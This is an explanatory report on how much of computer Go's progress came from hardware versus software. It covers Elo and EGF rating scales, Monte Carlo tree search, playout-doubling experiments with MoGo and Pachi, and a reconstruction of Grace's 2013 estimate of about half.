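# Hardware versus software in computer Go: the published estimates of how much each contributed

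## Measuring strength, measuring computation and dividing the credit

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968, finds programs ahead of human beginners by 1987, and dates the end of human superiority to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

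Over those five decades computers became vastly faster, and programmers found much better ways of choosing a move. Several authors have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from each. Go suits the question because it has a numerical measure of skill and a long record. The answer also matters outside Go. In an undergraduate thesis on chess and Go programs, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Araujo (2021) asks the same question to judge what happens to progress once computers stop getting cheaper so quickly.

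The published estimates range from a small fraction to nearly everything, and much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Some authors measure strength in rating points and others in traditional ranks. Some count the computation a program uses while it plays, and others count the computation used to train it. Some report a share of the total gain, while others report the variance explained (R²), the fraction of the differences in strength among programs that a fitted line on computing power accounts for. Dividing the credit is a harder problem, since a new program may be good only because it has a new machine to run on.

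### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating scale that most of the estimates use. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Draws are rare in Go, so the expected score is practically the chance of winning. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so E = 1/1.562, or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Solving the formula for the rating gap gives d = 400 × log10(E/(1−E)), so ratings can also be estimated from results. Grace notes that a later version of AlphaGo, announced in October 2017, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. That puts it 400 × log10(89/11), or about 363 points, ahead.

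Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so adding rating gaps amounts to multiplying odds. This is an assumption about how players behave. François Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016) gives an example in which A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The odds are four to one in each pairing, so they are sixteen to one for A against C, or 94.1%. Using a normal distribution instead gives 95.4%, and Labelle says he does not know which is right. The difference looks small for one link, but historical comparisons need many links. A strong modern program would win every game against one from the 1980s, so direct play cannot measure the gap between them. A historical gap of thousands of points is therefore always a sum of shorter gaps between programs closer in strength, and it is only as reliable as the assumption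 that those gaps add.

### Ranks, stones and the European scale

Go players had their own scale long before Elo. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then move up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale of nine dan grades, which are much closer together in strength. Amateur ranks are based on handicaps. A weaker player may put extra stones on the board before the game starts, and one rank is worth roughly one stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time.

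A difference in rank measures the handicap that evens a game, whereas a difference in Elo measures how often the stronger player wins without one. Converting between them requires knowing how many Elo points one stone is worth. A stone is worth more among strong players because they turn a small advantage into a win more reliably than weak players do.

The European Go Federation (EGF) publishes ratings that look like Elo ratings but are not. *EGF Official ratings system*, its description in the European Go Database, sets neighbouring ranks 100 points apart: 20 kyu is 100, 1 kyu is 2000, 1 dan is 2100 and 6 dan is 2600. A new professional starts at 2700, level with 7 dan, and each further professional grade adds only 30 points. A handicap of H stones counts as 100 × (H − 0.5) points. The formula subtracts half a stone because the first "stone" is only the right to move first without the usual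 compensation to the opponent.

This matches the common summary that 100 EGF points are one rank. Unlike in Elo, though, the win probability for a given gap depends on the players' strength. In that description the weaker player's chance is 1/(e^(D/a) + 1), where D is the gap in points and *a* shrinks from 200 for a 20 kyu to 70 for a 7 dan. (The Federation also subtracts a tiny correction, which its table omits.) A 20 kyu therefore has a 37.8% chance of beating someone one rank higher, and a 7 dan only 19.3%. The 100-point gap corresponds to about 87 Elo for the 20 kyu and 248 for the 7 dan.

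The Federation has since changed the curve. A contributor to the revision wrote in the Online Go Forum's *New EGF algorithm implemented* that the original was "more like a guess" because there was little data in 1996. The formula in use since 2021 appears in the source code of a rating library, Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*. Each player has a number β = −7 × ln(3300 − rating), and the weaker player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two βs. In the table, the win chances up to 2021 are the Federation's own, and the other figures are calculated from the two formulas.

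| Weaker player | Chance against one rank higher, until 2021 | Same gap in Elo | Chance against one rank higher, since 2021 | Same gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu (100) | 37.8% | 87 | 44.5% | 39 |
| 10 kyu (1100) | 33.9% | 116 | 41.9% | 57 |
| 1 dan (2100) | 26.9% | 174 | 35.2% | 106 |
| 7 dan (2700) | 19.3% | 248 | 21.8% | 222 |

The steps from 20 kyu to 1 dan add up to nearly 2,400 Elo on the Federation's old curve and about 1,190 on the new one. Other estimates of Elo per stone also vary. Labelle, writing before the change, collected estimates of about 50 on one Internet server, 148 for weaker players and 226 for stronger ones on another, and about 300 for professionals, the last by what he calls bold extrapolation. The American Go Association assumed a constant 270 or so, which he thinks is clearly too much for weak players.

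The new curve has better support than the old one because it rests on two decades of results. It also agrees with an earlier fit by Aleš Cieply, the system's founder. Dave de Vos, whose analysis led to the revision, cites Cieply's paper, apparently from 2001, in *Revised European go ratings*, a thread on the players' forum Life in 19x19. The paper's fitted slope, 7/(3300 − rating), is exactly the slope of the formula the Federation adopted twenty years later.

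The scale has also drifted and has a ceiling, and both affect any history that relies on it. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) found evidence that a player rated 2 dan in 2000 would have slipped to 1 dan by 2020 without playing any worse. A correction in 2021 raised one sample 1 kyu player from 1992 points to 2068, according to the British Go Association's *BGA Newsletter 276 March 2021* (2021). As a rating nears the ceiling of 3300, the Elo value of one more rank grows without limit. This is reasonable if perfect play is only a few stones beyond the best humans, but it puts the strongest programs' ratings close together. Using an earlier version of his curve, De Vos placed the 2015 AlphaGo at the equivalent of 7 dan professional and the 2017 AlphaGo Zero at a notional 20 dan professional. At 30 points a grade, the difference is 390 points, or about four stones.

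### Playouts and tree search

A chess program can get a fair idea of a position by counting the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a group's survival may depend on a fight that has not happened yet, so programmers struggled for decades to write a rule that judged a position quickly. A playout avoids the need for such a rule. The program plays the game to its end from the position in question, choosing moves for both sides at random or nearly so, and records who won. A single playout gives almost no information, but the fraction of wins over many is a usable estimate. Its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. For an even position, the error is about 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and half a point after 10,000. More playouts do not remove the error that comes from random players playing badly. A move may look good only because a random opponent keeps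 missing the reply.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs have used since 2006, deals with that by choosing which playouts to run. The program keeps a tree of positions in memory, with the current position at the root, and stores how often it has tried each move and how often that move won. It walks down the tree, picking the move with the highest score at each step. The score is typically the win rate so far plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried (a common form is w/n + c × √(ln N / n), with *w* wins in *n* tries of the move, *N* tries of the position and *c* a constant). At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, runs a playout from there, and updates the counts along the path. The program soon spends most of its tries on good replies, so it finds the reply that was missed in the previous paragraph. It can stop after any playout and play the move it has tried most, or keep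 running to build a deeper tree.

Monte Carlo programs made the effect of hardware measurable because they can use any amount of extra computation. A program that applies a fixed list of rules has no use for a faster machine. Older programs that searched every line to a set depth could use one, but each extra turn of depth multiplied the work. In Araujo's example, with ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes 1,000,000, and Go offers hundreds of moves. With a Monte Carlo program, researchers can run one copy with twice the playouts against another and measure the Elo per doubling, the rating gained when the same program gets twice the computation.

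### What counts as hardware

"Hardware improved" can describe quite different events. A manufacturer may sell a faster chip for the same price. A company may buy a thousand chips where a hobbyist had one. Or somebody may let the program think for a minute per move instead of five seconds. The search cannot tell these apart, at least to a first approximation (a thousand chips working in parallel waste some effort that a single chip a thousand times faster would not). All of them raise the same product:

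operations per move = (operations per second per dollar) × (dollars of machine) × (seconds per move)

Only the first factor is progress in computing as most people understand it. The second is willingness to pay, and the third requires only patience. Araujo counts operations and objects to studies that measure computing capital in dollars, since dollars do not show how much work the machine did. Operations are the right unit for explaining why a program plays well, but a poor one for predicting progress at a constant budget, because a count of operations does not separate a surge in corporate spending from twenty years of chip design.

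Since about 2016, it has also been ambiguous which computation to count. The leading programs judge positions with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose millions of adjustable numbers a computer has tuned on example games. Training computation is used beforehand to tune the network, and playing computation is used to choose moves during a game. A network that took a warehouse of processors to train can run on a laptop, where it plays far better than any program could on the same hardware a few years earlier. An author who counts only playing computation will credit that whole gain to software, while one who counts training computation will credit much of it to hardware.

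### Growth accounting

The standard way of dividing the credit comes from economics. Economists explain a country's output by its inputs, and Araujo writes the relation for computing as Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ, where Y is output, L is labour, K is ordinary capital, IT is computing capital, and A is a multiplier. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they measure the inputs, estimate how much each contributed, and call the remainder productivity.

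For Go programs the same procedure reduces to one line. Let R₀ and R₁ be the Elo ratings of the best program at the start and end of a period, C₀ and C₁ the computation available to each, and *e* the Elo per doubling. Then

hardware share = e × log₂(C₁/C₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

and the software share is one minus that. Software here is a residual in the economist's sense. It takes in new algorithms, tuning, the removal of bugs and every error in the other three quantities.

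The estimated hardware share depends heavily on which increases in computation count as hardware and how much Elo each doubling is worth. In an invented example, the best program gains 1,000 Elo while chips at a given price become 8 times faster (three doublings), teams use machines that are 16 times more expensive (four doublings), and thinking time doubles (one doubling). At 60 Elo per doubling, hardware accounts for 48% of the gain if all eight doublings count and 18% if only the faster chips do. At 100 Elo per doubling, hardware accounts for 80% or 30% of the same gain.

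The choice of scale distorts the split just as much. Suppose an author knows from tests that faster machines were worth 400 Elo, and from tournament records that programs climbed ten ranks. At 50 Elo per rank, the low end of Labelle's list, the total gain is 500 Elo and the hardware share is 80%. At the American association's 270 Elo per rank, the gain is 2,700 and the share is 15%. Measuring both gains in ranks avoids the conversion, but hardware's share then depends on where on the ladder each gain fell. If faster machines had taken a program from 20 kyu to 1 dan and better methods had taken it from there to 7 dan, hardware would account for 20 of the 26 ranks, or 77%, but about 59% of the Elo on the current European curve.

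### Two programs and two machines

All of that is uncertainty about measurements, and better measurements would reduce it. A different difficulty remains even when every number is exact. Take an old and a new program, an old and a new machine, and suppose somebody has rated all four combinations:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1000 | 1050 |
| New program | 1200 | 1600 |

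The new program on the new machine is rated 600 Elo above the old program on the old machine. Hardware's share of that gain depends on which is changed first, and either order is a correct way to calculate it. If the machine is changed first, the rating rises from 1000 to 1050 and the new program adds the remaining 550, so hardware's share is 50/600, or 8%. If the program is changed first, the rating rises to 1200 and the new machine adds 400, so hardware's share is 67%.

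They differ because the value of the better program depends on the machine. The machine alone adds 50 points and the program alone adds 200. The other 350 points, more than half of the total, appear only when both are present, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

The obvious compromise is to average the two orders, which gives hardware (50 + 400)/2 = 225 points, or 37.5%. Averaging treats the two factors alike, and the shares always add up to the total. But it splits the 350 joint points in half, and nothing in the four ratings justifies an equal split. One could instead divide them in proportion to what each factor achieves alone, 50 to 200, which would give hardware 20% of the total. In a footnote, Araujo counts improvements that depend on increased computing power as part of that increase, such as a wasteful algorithm that wins once it has enough computation. Applied to the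 table, that rule gives hardware all of the joint gain and a share of 67%.

The average also depends on whether the new program counts as one improvement or several. Suppose it consists of two changes to the old program, each useless without the other. The four ratings in the table stay the same, but there are now three improvements to put in order, and the machine comes first, second or last equally often. It adds 50 points when it comes first or second, because the program is still incomplete, and 400 when it comes last. The average is 167 points, or 28%, which is almost ten percentage points lower than when the program counted as one improvement.

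History does not settle which to credit first either, because machines and programs improved in many small alternating steps, and each such path gives its own share. If better programs always make extra speed more valuable, hardware's share must fall between 8% and 67%, but the exact figure depends on the path. The size of the interaction also depends on the rating scale. If the lower part of the scale is stretched until the step from 1000 to 1050 is as long as the one from 1200 to 1600, the joint gain disappears. Go ranks stretch the scale in that direction, since weak players' ranks are worth fewer Elo points.

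Authors seldom have all four ratings. Tournaments supply the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one. The other two combinations require somebody to move a program to a machine it was not written for, and few people have done so. Growth accounting instead uses the Elo gain per doubling measured on one program, so the result again depends on which program is chosen. If the new machine in the example is sixteen times faster (four doublings), the old program gains 12.5 Elo per doubling and the new one gains 100. Hardware's share is then 8% using the old program's figure and 67% using the new program's.

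## What doubling the computation bought Monte Carlo Go programs

The Elo-per-doubling figure in Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is based on two experiments. The programmer Don Dailey ran one in 2008 with the programs MoGo and FatMan, and Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly ran the other in 2011 with their own program, Pachi. Grace read both as showing gains "in the region of 100" Elo per doubling for the newer machine, shrinking as the number of playouts increased. That is a fair summary of the middle of the curves, but the measurements range from about 400 Elo down to about 50, depending on the number of playouts, the board and the opponent.

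### MoGo and FatMan

Dailey set up a series of levels, each with twice the playouts per move of the one below. MoGo, among the strongest programs of its day, started at 64 playouts. FatMan was much weaker and started at 1,024, which made the two about equal at their lowest levels. GNU Go, an older open-source program that does not use Monte Carlo search, also played, and Dailey fixed its rating at 1800 to anchor the scale.

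Grace does not give the study's board size, which was 9×9. In *Go questions*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, calls it an old 9×9 study. Players on the Go forum Life in 19x19 also took it to be a 9×9 study when they argued over whether its trend would hold on the full 19×19 board. One of them, topazg, copied the upper part of MoGo's results in *Computer are strong?!*. The lower part comes from a message that Dailey sent to a mailing list and that McIntyre (2008) forwarded to GNU Go's developers in *Is Rémi correct?*. The table combines the two parts and shows every second level. Its playout counts rest on the assumption that levels with the same rating in both lists are the same level, and its gains per doubling are calculated from the ratings.

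| MoGo's playouts per move, 9×9 | Rating in the study | Elo per doubling since the row above | Rating from games against GNU Go only | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 688 | | 1004 | |
| 512 | 1331 | 322 | 1534 | 265 |
| 2,048 | 1751 | 210 | 1814 | 140 |
| 8,192 | 2058 | 154 | 2016 | 101 |
| 32,768 | 2347 | 145 | 2234 | 109 |
| 131,072 | 2580 | 117 | 2284 | 25 |
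| 524,288 | 2757 | 89 | | |
| 2,097,152 | 2893 | 68 | | |

In the study's own ratings, doubling the number of playouts added about 100 Elo only between roughly 30,000 and 500,000 playouts. Four doublings from 128 playouts added over 1,000 Elo, while four from 131,072 added about 310. Multiplying a single Elo figure by the number of doublings in a historical period therefore requires knowing how many playouts the programs ran at the time.

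The unequal starting points also indicate how much the software contributed. If MoGo with 64 playouts plays about as well as FatMan with 1,024, MoGo's better software is equivalent to 16 times as many playouts, or four doublings, at that strength. But some playouts take longer than others. A program that checks each simulated move against a list of patterns needs more time per playout than one that picks moves almost at random. If a MoGo playout took four times as long as a FatMan playout (an invented figure), MoGo's advantage on the same machine would be only fourfold.

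### Playing against copies of oneself

Most of the opponents used to rate MoGo in the study were Monte Carlo programs, and many were MoGo itself at a neighbouring level. Rémi, presumably Coulom, had argued on the mailing list that this inflates the gains. The likely reason is that two copies of a program have the same weaknesses. The copy with more playouts finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more, so a small advantage decides many games. Against a different program, some games are decided by mistakes that extra playouts do not fix.

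Dailey tested the claim by playing MoGo's levels against GNU Go alone, mostly with 500 games per level (right-hand columns of the table). Over the nine doublings up to 65,536 playouts, MoGo gained 1,315 Elo, about a quarter less than the 1,782 in the study. Dailey had expected the two sets of ratings to disagree somewhat but was surprised by how much they did. The rating gaps between programs do not add up here as the Elo formula requires.

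The check is weak at both ends. MoGo won about 1% of its games at the lowest level and 95% at 65,536 playouts, and when scores are that lopsided, a few games can change the rating a lot. The drop to 25 Elo per doubling in the table comes from only 259 games at the last level, and its margin of error is over 70 points. Dailey had also set GNU Go to a different playing level from the one in the study. He began a rerun at the right level, with 1,000 games for each of the two lowest MoGo versions, and got ratings of 1003 and 1202, compared with 688 and 1093 in the study. The mismatch at the bottom was therefore real, but results against one opponent can't show which scale is more accurate.

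### Pachi on the full board

In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) tested their program on the 19×19 board against Fuego 1.1, an open-source Monte Carlo program from the University of Alberta. Fuego ran a constant 550,000 playouts per move, while Pachi's playouts rose from 15,625 to 8,000,000 per move, which is nine doublings. Each test consisted of 5,000 games. They stopped at 8,000,000 playouts because Pachi was taking up to two minutes per move and a game lasted more than nine hours.

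Pachi was about three stones stronger than Fuego when both had about four seconds a move. To keep the games close, Baudiš and Gailly had Pachi play White with a komi of −50.5. Komi is the points White normally receives for moving second, so a negative komi made Pachi start behind. They repeated the measurements at −22.5. The two curves had much the same shape and differed by a roughly constant number of Elo points, which suggests that the handicap did not produce the result.

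Pachi gained about 100 Elo per doubling in the middle of the range, where it and Fuego had equal machines and time. The gain fell to about 50 Elo at the top of the range, with no sign of a plateau. Tournament play in 2011 was already close to the top. Pachi needed about four seconds for 250,000 playouts on 16 threads, so half a minute on the same machine would allow nearly two million. Baudiš and Gailly found that one extra handicap stone was worth about 70 Elo against Fuego, so a doubling was worth about 1.4 stones in the middle of the range and 0.7 at the top.

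Baudiš and Gailly (2011) directly measured how self-play affects the estimated gain from doubling computation. Going from one processor core to two, at a fixed thinking time, made Pachi 380 Elo stronger when its opponent was the one-core Pachi, but only 150 Elo stronger when the opponent was Fuego. Those gains correspond to expected scores of 90% and 70%. In their conference slides for *Pachi*, they asked other researchers to avoid self-play experiments altogether.

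Grace explains the figure of 100 Elo by saying that, around the middle of the range, a Go program has roughly a 65% chance of beating the same program with half the computing power. That is the right conversion of 100 Elo, but Pachi's 100 Elo came from games against Fuego, and Pachi would have won more often against itself with half the playouts. The error doesn't affect her figure, which, at least for Pachi, was measured in the better way, against a different program.

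Fuego is still a single opponent, and it searches in much the same way as Pachi, so it probably shares some of Pachi's weaknesses. Coulom guessed that the returns diminish faster against humans. Baudiš and Gailly give some rough evidence from the KGS Go server, where Pachi mostly played humans. It held a rank of 1 dan with 8 threads on a desktop processor, and 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. The two-rank gain took 176 times as many threads, or about seven and a half doublings. If KGS ranks are spaced like the European ones, two ranks at that level are worth about 220 Elo, or about 30 Elo per doubling. The human opponents don't explain all of the shortfall, because most of those doublings came from adding machines to a cluster, and Pachi used clusters badly even against Fuego.

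### Small boards, large boards and shrinking gains

In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), MoGo's developers Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues played the program on both boards against a copy of itself with half the playouts. The Elo figures below are converted from their win rates.

| Playouts of the weaker copy | Stronger copy wins, 9×9 | In Elo | Stronger copy wins, 19×19 | In Elo |
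|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

At 1,000 playouts, a doubling was worth two and a half times as much on 19×19 as on 9×9. At 256,000 playouts, it was worth slightly less on 19×19 than on 9×9, though the margin of error on the 19×19 result is about ±12 Elo. Dailey's 9×9 figures could therefore be too low or too high for 19×19, depending on the number of playouts. These are all self-play results, so they probably overstate the gain against other opponents.

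A playout also takes longer on the larger board. One of the forum posters timed his own program and found 9×9 playouts about 4.7 times faster than 19×19 ones, close to the ratio of the boards' areas (361 to 81). A machine that runs 65,536 playouts per move on 9×9 would run about 14,000 in the same time on 19×19. At that number, MoGo's strength on the larger board was still rising steeply with more playouts.

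Gains from extra computation shrink partly because more playouts rarely change the chosen move once the sampling error is small. Bourki and colleagues also blame the bias that remains from badly played simulations. Their examples are capturing races that beginners can solve, in which two groups surround each other and the first to run out of breathing space dies. In one, Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 playouts per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000.

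They tried removing RAVE, a shortcut that credits a move with the results of simulations in which it was played later, because other programmers suspected it of causing such errors, but the errors remained. They also added a solver for capturing races. In a position where Black did need to play in the race, the solver raised the share of good moves from 32% to 79%, but no version with the solver won more than half of its games against the ordinary MoGo. A solver can work out the result of a race without showing how the race affects the rest of the board.

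Researchers disagreed about whether the gains from more computation eventually stop. Bourki and colleagues cite Hideki Kato, whose Monte Carlo program reached a plateau against GNU Go. Baudiš and Gailly saw no plateau for Pachi, and they note that Richard Segal had found a similar curve for Fuego, though only in self-play. Segal played Fuego on 19×19 against a copy with half the thinking time and fitted a curve to the shrinking gains. The fitted curve levelled off well below expert play, but he acknowledged that a ceiling and a very slow rise would look the same over the range he could measure. The distinction matters little for the years these experiments cover, because the programs had not reached the point where the two would differ.

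### Playouts as a stand-in for machine speed

Grace calls the number of playouts a very good proxy for computation, and the evidence supports her for one program on one machine. Baudiš and Gailly found that Pachi on a single core needed 21.7 ± 0.5 times as much thinking time to match Pachi on 22 cores. Splitting the work among cores that share memory therefore lost almost no efficiency.

Adding machines to a cluster differs from using a faster chip because the machines have to exchange search results. Pachi's machines did this over an ordinary network, and only for the candidate moves in the current position. Going from 2 machines to 64 added 200 Elo against Fuego, or 40 per doubling. It added 160 without a mechanism that steered the machines towards different moves. At 128 machines the total gain was still about 200, although it was 340 in self-play. MoGo gained more on 19×19, where 32 machines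 beat one in 95% of games, or about 100 Elo per doubling. On 9×9 the same comparison gave 76%, or about 40 Elo per doubling. Both MoGo figures come from self-play. Doubling computation by adding machines can thus add less than half as much Elo as doubling it with a faster chip.

Playout counts are a poor way to compare programs. Pachi's 250,000 playouts and Fuego's 550,000 took the same time, partly because Fuego's count includes simulations left over from earlier moves. Which program was stronger also depended on how much computation they had. With about 5,000 playouts per move Pachi was 110 Elo weaker than Fuego, at 20,000 they were about even, and with four seconds a move on 16 threads Pachi was three stones ahead. Pachi gained more from added computation, so the Elo per doubling measured on Pachi is higher than it would have been on Fuego.

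The value of Pachi's individual features also depended on the number of playouts. Baudiš and Gailly switched off one feature at a time at about 5,000, 20,000 and 250,000 playouts. Removing the rule that makes simulated players capture or rescue threatened stones lowered Pachi's rating by 563, 700 and 949 Elo, respectively. Removing the small patterns that guide simulated moves lowered it by 324, 447 and 502. The opponent was GNU Go at the lowest setting and Fuego at the other two, so the first increase in each series reflects a change of opponent as well as more playouts. But both losses also grew between 20,000 and 250,000 playouts, against the same opponent. By contrast, a statistic that favours points whose ownership tends to go with winning added as much as 69 Elo at the lowest setting and only about 10 at the highest.

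## Grace's 2013 survey and its estimate of about half

Grace used the doubling experiments to work out how much of the progress in Go was left for software to explain. Her survey covers six areas: game playing (chess and Go), Boolean satisfiability, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it because it wanted to know how quickly AI systems might improve once they could work on their own software, and thought past progress in ordinary algorithms was a reasonable place to start. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* (2013), defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. It doesn't specify whether that means the old hardware or the new, and the two can give different answers if better programs need better machines.

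Grace writes that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, while hardware doublings gave diminishing Elo gains "on a scale consistent with accounting for around half of all progress". "Consistent with" makes this a weak claim, since the same evidence could also be consistent with a third or three quarters. In her conclusion she writes, a little more firmly, that the yearly gains in chess and Go point to roughly equal contributions from hardware and algorithms.

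The survey's headline figure for the six areas is that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The percentage is relative to the hardware gain, not to total progress. If the software gain is *r* times the hardware gain, software's share of the total is *r*/(1 + *r*), so algorithms supplied between one third (*r* = 0.5) and one half (*r* = 1) of the progress, and hardware supplied the rest.

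### The evidence for a stone a year

Grace collected several records of how strong Go programs were at different times. One came from the Ing Challenge, in which the winner of a yearly computer tournament took handicap stones against teenagers rated about 6 dan on the European scale, with larger prizes for smaller handicaps. Another came from the KGS server, where Zen19, a version of Zen, one of the best programs of the time, played. Grace also collected estimates of past programs' strength from David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, and from Sensei's Library, a wiki written by Go players.

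| Record | Period | Rate of progress, according to Grace | Weaknesses she mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ing Challenge handicaps | 1988 at the earliest, to 2000 | a bit under one stone a year | uneven progress, in steps of two stones; no ready data on hardware or thinking time |
| Estimates by Fotland and Sensei's Library | 1980s to 2013 | no separate rate | guesswork for the years before KGS, when programs seldom had ratings |
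| Ratings of entrants in KGS tournaments | 2005 to 2013 | no separate rate | many entrants had no rating; hardware varied |
| Sensei's Library list of KGS program ratings | about 2007 to 2012 | around one stone a year | offered only as a check on the tournament ratings |
| Zen19 on KGS | 2009 to 2013 | close to one dan a year | a single program; KGS programs may run on any hardware |

Only the guesses cover all three decades. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so never earned ratings. The claim of three decades of steady progress therefore rests on players' opinions for the 1980s, the Ing Challenge for the 1990s, and measured ratings from 2005 on.

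The Ing results are better evidence than opinions, but converting them into ranks is uncertain. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year. If each stone is worth one rank, the best program improved from about 12 kyu to about 8 kyu in that year. However, human players seldom use more than nine stones, so little is known about whether the rule holds at 17. The record did not change during another three-year period.

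The KGS ratings are the best evidence, because they come from many games against people. The Sensei's Library list adds less support than it seems to, because its data come from the same server. Grace calls it a reasonable check because its compilers probably extracted the data in a different way. But if KGS ranks drifted, or if programmers moved to bigger machines over the years, either change would look like progress in both records. Her chart for 2009 to 2013 also leaves out programs that never reached a dan rank.

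Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, near the start of the KGS records, yet Grace found that Go programs improved fairly consistently on a scale of a few years. One reason may be that the method first succeeded on the small 9×9 board. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) note that it took programs to 1 dan at that size. Its benefits could have reached full-board play gradually as programmers improved the method and machines got faster.

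### Reconstructing the half

The survey contains no calculation for Go, so the one below is a reconstruction. Grace describes her general method as taking overall progress and subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, understood her Go and chess estimates the same way. In their description, she took the gain per hardware doubling from the literature and credited software with all the Elo that Moore's law did not explain. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use it loosely for computing power in general.)

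The calculation needs three numbers besides the stone a year:

- **Elo per doubling.** The survey puts it in the region of 100. In its chess chapter, it also says that a sixfold speed-up gives a Go program around 260 Elo in the middle of the range. Six times is 2.58 doublings, so that is 101 Elo each.
- **Doubling time.** The usual versions of Moore's law are 18 and 24 months. The slower one fits a remark by the economist Robin Hanson, who discussed a draft of the survey in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which is 20 doublings in 40 years.
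- **Elo per stone.** The survey gives no value. A stone worth 100 Elo is a convenient round number.

At 100 Elo per doubling, hardware adds 100 × 12/24 = 50 Elo a year if speed doubles every 24 months, and 100 × 12/18 = 67 Elo if it doubles every 18 months. Programs gained about 100 Elo a year in total, so hardware accounts for 50 to 67% of the gain and software for the remaining 33 to 50%. The software gain is therefore 50 to 100% as large as the hardware gain, the same range as in the survey's headline. The match is probably a coincidence, since the headline summarises six areas and the inputs here are round numbers. Still, the stated result for Go follows from plausible inputs without special adjustment.

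### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one number in that calculation. Most of the alternative numbers come from the measurements in the two previous sections. A hardware share above 100% would mean that software had become worse, because faster machines alone should have produced more progress than occurred.

| What changes | New value | Hardware share, speed doubling every 24 months | Hardware share, speed doubling every 18 months |
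|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 50% | 67% |
| Elo per stone | 50, the low end of Labelle's list | 100% | 133% |
| Elo per stone | 70, Pachi against Fuego | 71% | 95% |
| Elo per stone | 174, a 1 dan on the European curve in force in 2013 | 29% | 38% |
| Elo per stone | 270, American Go Association | 19% | 25% |
| Elo per doubling | 30, Pachi on KGS, mostly against humans | 15% | 20% |
| Elo per doubling | 50, Pachi near 8 million playouts | 25% | 33% |
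| Elo per doubling | 150, Pachi from one core to two, against Fuego | 75% | 100% |
| Stones per year | 0.8, a guess at "a bit under" one | 63% | 83% |

The doubling time matters as much as the other inputs, but its plausible range is narrower. With the other inputs unchanged, hardware would account for the whole gain if the doubling time were 12 months, and for a third of it if the doubling time were 36 months. Such rates are unlikely for chips at a constant price over thirty years, but quite possible for the machines actually used, if programmers spent increasing amounts or kept old computers.

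Uncertainty about the value of a stone weakens Grace's estimate the most. Nobody measured that value for the programs in Grace's records, and the published values for humans differ by a factor of more than five.

Taking both numbers from the same experiment reduces the problem. In Baudiš and Gailly's games against Fuego, a doubling was worth 1.4 stones in the middle of the range and 0.7 at the top, so the calculation doesn't need Elo. At one stone of progress a year, hardware's share is 71 to 95% in the middle and 36 to 48% at the top. Tournament programs in 2011 were close to the top, so 36 to 48% is the better estimate for the last few years of the survey, though it rests on one pair of similar programs.

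Extending any of these figures back thirty years is also difficult because a stone is worth more Elo among strong players than among weak ones, so steady progress of a stone a year is not steady in Elo. Grace notes that when progress slows by one measure, it always accelerates by another. Suppose programs climbed from 20 kyu to 6 dan over the thirty years, roughly the span of her charts. That is 25 ranks, or slightly less than one a year. Hardware doubled 15 to 20 times in that period, which at 100 Elo per doubling is 1,500 to 2,000 Elo.

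On the European rating curve in use when Grace wrote, the climb is about 3,340 Elo, so hardware's share is 45 to 60%, again about half. On the curve the European Go Federation adopted in 2021, the same climb is about 1,850 Elo, which raises hardware's share to 81 to 108%. The second calculation uses the same programs, machines and doubling experiments, and differs only in its revised estimate of how often one human beats another.

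On the revised curve, hardware's share of the progress also changes with playing strength. The step up from 20 kyu is worth 39 Elo, which is less than the gain from a year of faster hardware. The step up from 6 dan is worth 187 Elo, and a year of faster hardware provides 27 to 36% of it. The difference would be larger if each doubling of computing power added less Elo than the one before. A single share for three decades therefore averages very different periods. The Elo per doubling used to calculate it also comes from Monte Carlo programs, so it may not apply to programs written before 2006.

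### Which machines the programs ran on

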